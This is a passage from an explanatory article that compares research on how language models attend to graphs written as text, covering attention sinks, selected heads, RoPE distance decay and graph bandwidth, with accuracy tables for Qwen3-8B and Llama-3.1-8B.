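Models already fine-tuned on graph problems hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already produced a similar focus on structure.

The gain for Qwen3-8B comes from five of the nine tasks, all yes-or-no questions, such as whether a graph contains a cycle. Its scores didn't change on the other four, which ask for a number or a sequence of nodes, and three of those scores stayed at zero. Before the change, the model also scored 0.3% when asked whether a molecule is toxic. Guessing should score far higher, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers.

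Some of the improved scores look like the result of models giving the same answer every time. On a test of whether molecules inhibit HIV, three models scored exactly 93.2%, and a fourth, fine-tuned on molecules, scored 6.8%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the first three models always answered "no" and the fourth always answered "yes". If this inference is right, part of the gain may come from getting the models to answer at all, not from a better reading of the graph. Repeated answers can't easily explain Qwen3-8B's 90.5% on cycles unless nearly all the correct answers in that test are the same.

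### Do the selected heads carry the graph?

Liu's team used the target matrix to find heads that seemed to follow the graph, but their main results come from changing every head in the layers that contain them. They also tried changing only the selected heads, and changing all heads in all layers. For Qwen3-8B, the accuracy in percent was:

| Edge list and change | Cycle | Two groups | Path through all nodes | Blood–brain barrier | Toxicity |
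|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no change | 39.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Standard, selected heads only | 14.3 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Standard, selected layers | 90.5 | 57.0 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 |
| Standard, all layers | 81.0 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Ungrouped edges, no change | 31.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Ungrouped edges, selected layers | 84.3 | 59.3 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 48.8 |

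("Two groups" asks whether one can split the nodes into two groups so that every edge runs between them. The last two columns are questions about molecules.)

Strengthening the selected heads lowered all five scores, though it should have raised them if those heads carried the graph and the sink was suppressing it. Liu and colleagues think that changing a few heads disrupts how the heads of a layer work together. If so, the gain depends on heads that didn't match the sawtooth, and a general reduction of the sink explains it at least as well. On the three graph tasks, changing every layer without selecting anything gave Qwen3-8B most of the benefit, and on one task a larger benefit.

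Llama-3.1-8B fits the original claim better. Changing only its selected heads raised four of the five scores slightly and left the fifth the same. Changing all its layers lowered accuracy on the two-groups task from 23.5% to 0.8%, so the choice of layers matters in that model. But the selected layers are in the middle of the network, and middle layers might be the right place to weaken the sink for other reasons. Liu's team compared several ways of choosing layers but did not test a random choice of the same number of middle layers.

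They answer the objection that grouping creates the pattern with runs on ungrouped edge lists, shown in the last two rows of the table, where the gains were about as large. They take this to show that the heads are "fundamental to structural reasoning" and don't merely detect a layout. They describe grouping as a tool for finding the heads and say the models don't need it afterwards.

The reply shows that the method works without grouping. It doesn't show that the sawtooth follows the graph, because the formula raises every token except the sink, whatever the edge order. Testing that would require measuring attention on ungrouped lists. When the edges of node 0 are scattered among others, the target breaks into separate patches far from the diagonal. A head that followed the graph would attend to those patches, while a head that followed distance would still attend to a band along the diagonal.

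One of the team's own tests makes a general effect more likely. They applied SLASH to judging the sentiment of sentences written as grammatical graphs, a task for which they consider the graph largely irrelevant. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 58.3% in Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 51.3% to 61.3% in Qwen3-8B, the model that had gained most on graph problems.

### Why distance matters for graphs

Even a head that does follow edges may find some of them too far away. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, connect RoPE with a property called graph bandwidth. Write the nodes of a graph in some order and find the edge that spans the most places. The bandwidth is the smallest value this longest span can have in any order:

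$$B(G)=\min_{\text{orders }\pi}\ \max_{(u,v)\in E}|\pi(u)-\pi(v)|$$

A simple chain has a bandwidth of 1, while the tree of 73 nodes has a bandwidth of at least 18. In any order, the first and last nodes are 72 places apart and a path of at most four edges connects them, so at least one of those edges must span 18 places or more. In both orders considered above for Guan's prompts, the longest edge spans 64 places.

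Loveland and colleagues calculate how much of a logit survives at a given distance. If every RoPE frequency contributes equally to the match between two tokens, the expected fraction that remains at offset δ is about

$$\bar r(\delta)=1-\frac{\ln\delta+0.577}{\ln b}$$

where b is the base that sets the frequencies, 10,000 in Llama 2. The fraction is 0.62 at offset 18 and 0.49 at offset 64, and each doubling of the distance costs another 7.5 percentage points. With 100 tokens of text per node, even the best order of this tree would have an edge spanning about 1,800 tokens, where only 0.12 remains. A better order can reduce the loss, but the bandwidth limits by how much.

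The assumption of equal contributions is the weak point, because trained heads specialise. A head that relies on a slow frequency such as 0.0027, as one layer did in the letter-matching model of Urrutia's team, keeps 98.5% of its logit at offset 64. The formula therefore describes an average tendency, not a limit on what a trained head can do. Loveland's team confirmed the decay in a simulation, but generated the queries and keys under the same assumptions.

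They also tested Qwen2.5-3B on a task that depends on the graph's connections. Each prompt lists nodes with their labels and neighbours, and the model has to name the most common label among one node's neighbours. In a late layer, they ranked all tokens by how strongly the final token attends to them. The neighbours' labels ranked lower when they were further from that node, and at similar distances they ranked lower when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, measured in the quarter of heads with the strongest matches before RoPE.

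An intervention by Loveland and colleagues provides better evidence. In the first half of the layers, it adds a bonus to the attention logits between tokens of different nodes, inversely proportional to the number of edges between them. On this task, with graphs from Cora, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.4% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3% to 87.9% in Ministral-3B. When the models classified real papers from their text, accuracy rose by at most 5 points, and in several cases, mostly with Ministral-3B, it fell by up to 1.8 points. Unlike SLASH, this method gives the model information about where the edges are, so its success suggests that the models' own attention doesn't follow them closely enough.

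### Whether the two papers conflict

The observations don't conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Guan and colleagues gave the model one token per node and averaged over all heads, while Liu and colleagues wrote out the edges as text and picked particular heads in the middle layers. A few heads could have a clear sawtooth and still barely change an average over the roughly one thousand heads of Llama 2 7B. The distance between related tokens also differs. A second-order node and its parent can be 64 tokens apart in Guan's tree, while the grouping in Liu's edge lists puts every related token nearby.

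The interpretations do conflict. Guan's team attribute the weak use of connections to "inherent architectural constraints", while Liu's team attribute it to a sink that hides an ability the model already has. *From Sequence to Structure*, a 2025 study, gives the second view some independent support, as its analysis finds that transformers of this type can identify substructures in graphs given as text. But this ability doesn't imply that the model stores the graph in a sawtooth or a diagonal line.

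On current evidence, the layout of the prompt explains both shapes at least as well as the graph does. A parallel line in Guan's tree would connect mostly unrelated nodes, and a head that attends to nearby tokens would reproduce much of Liu's sawtooth. Changing the order of the text while keeping the same graph, then recording which tokens the selected heads attend to, could prove either explanation wrong. Neither team has published that measurement.
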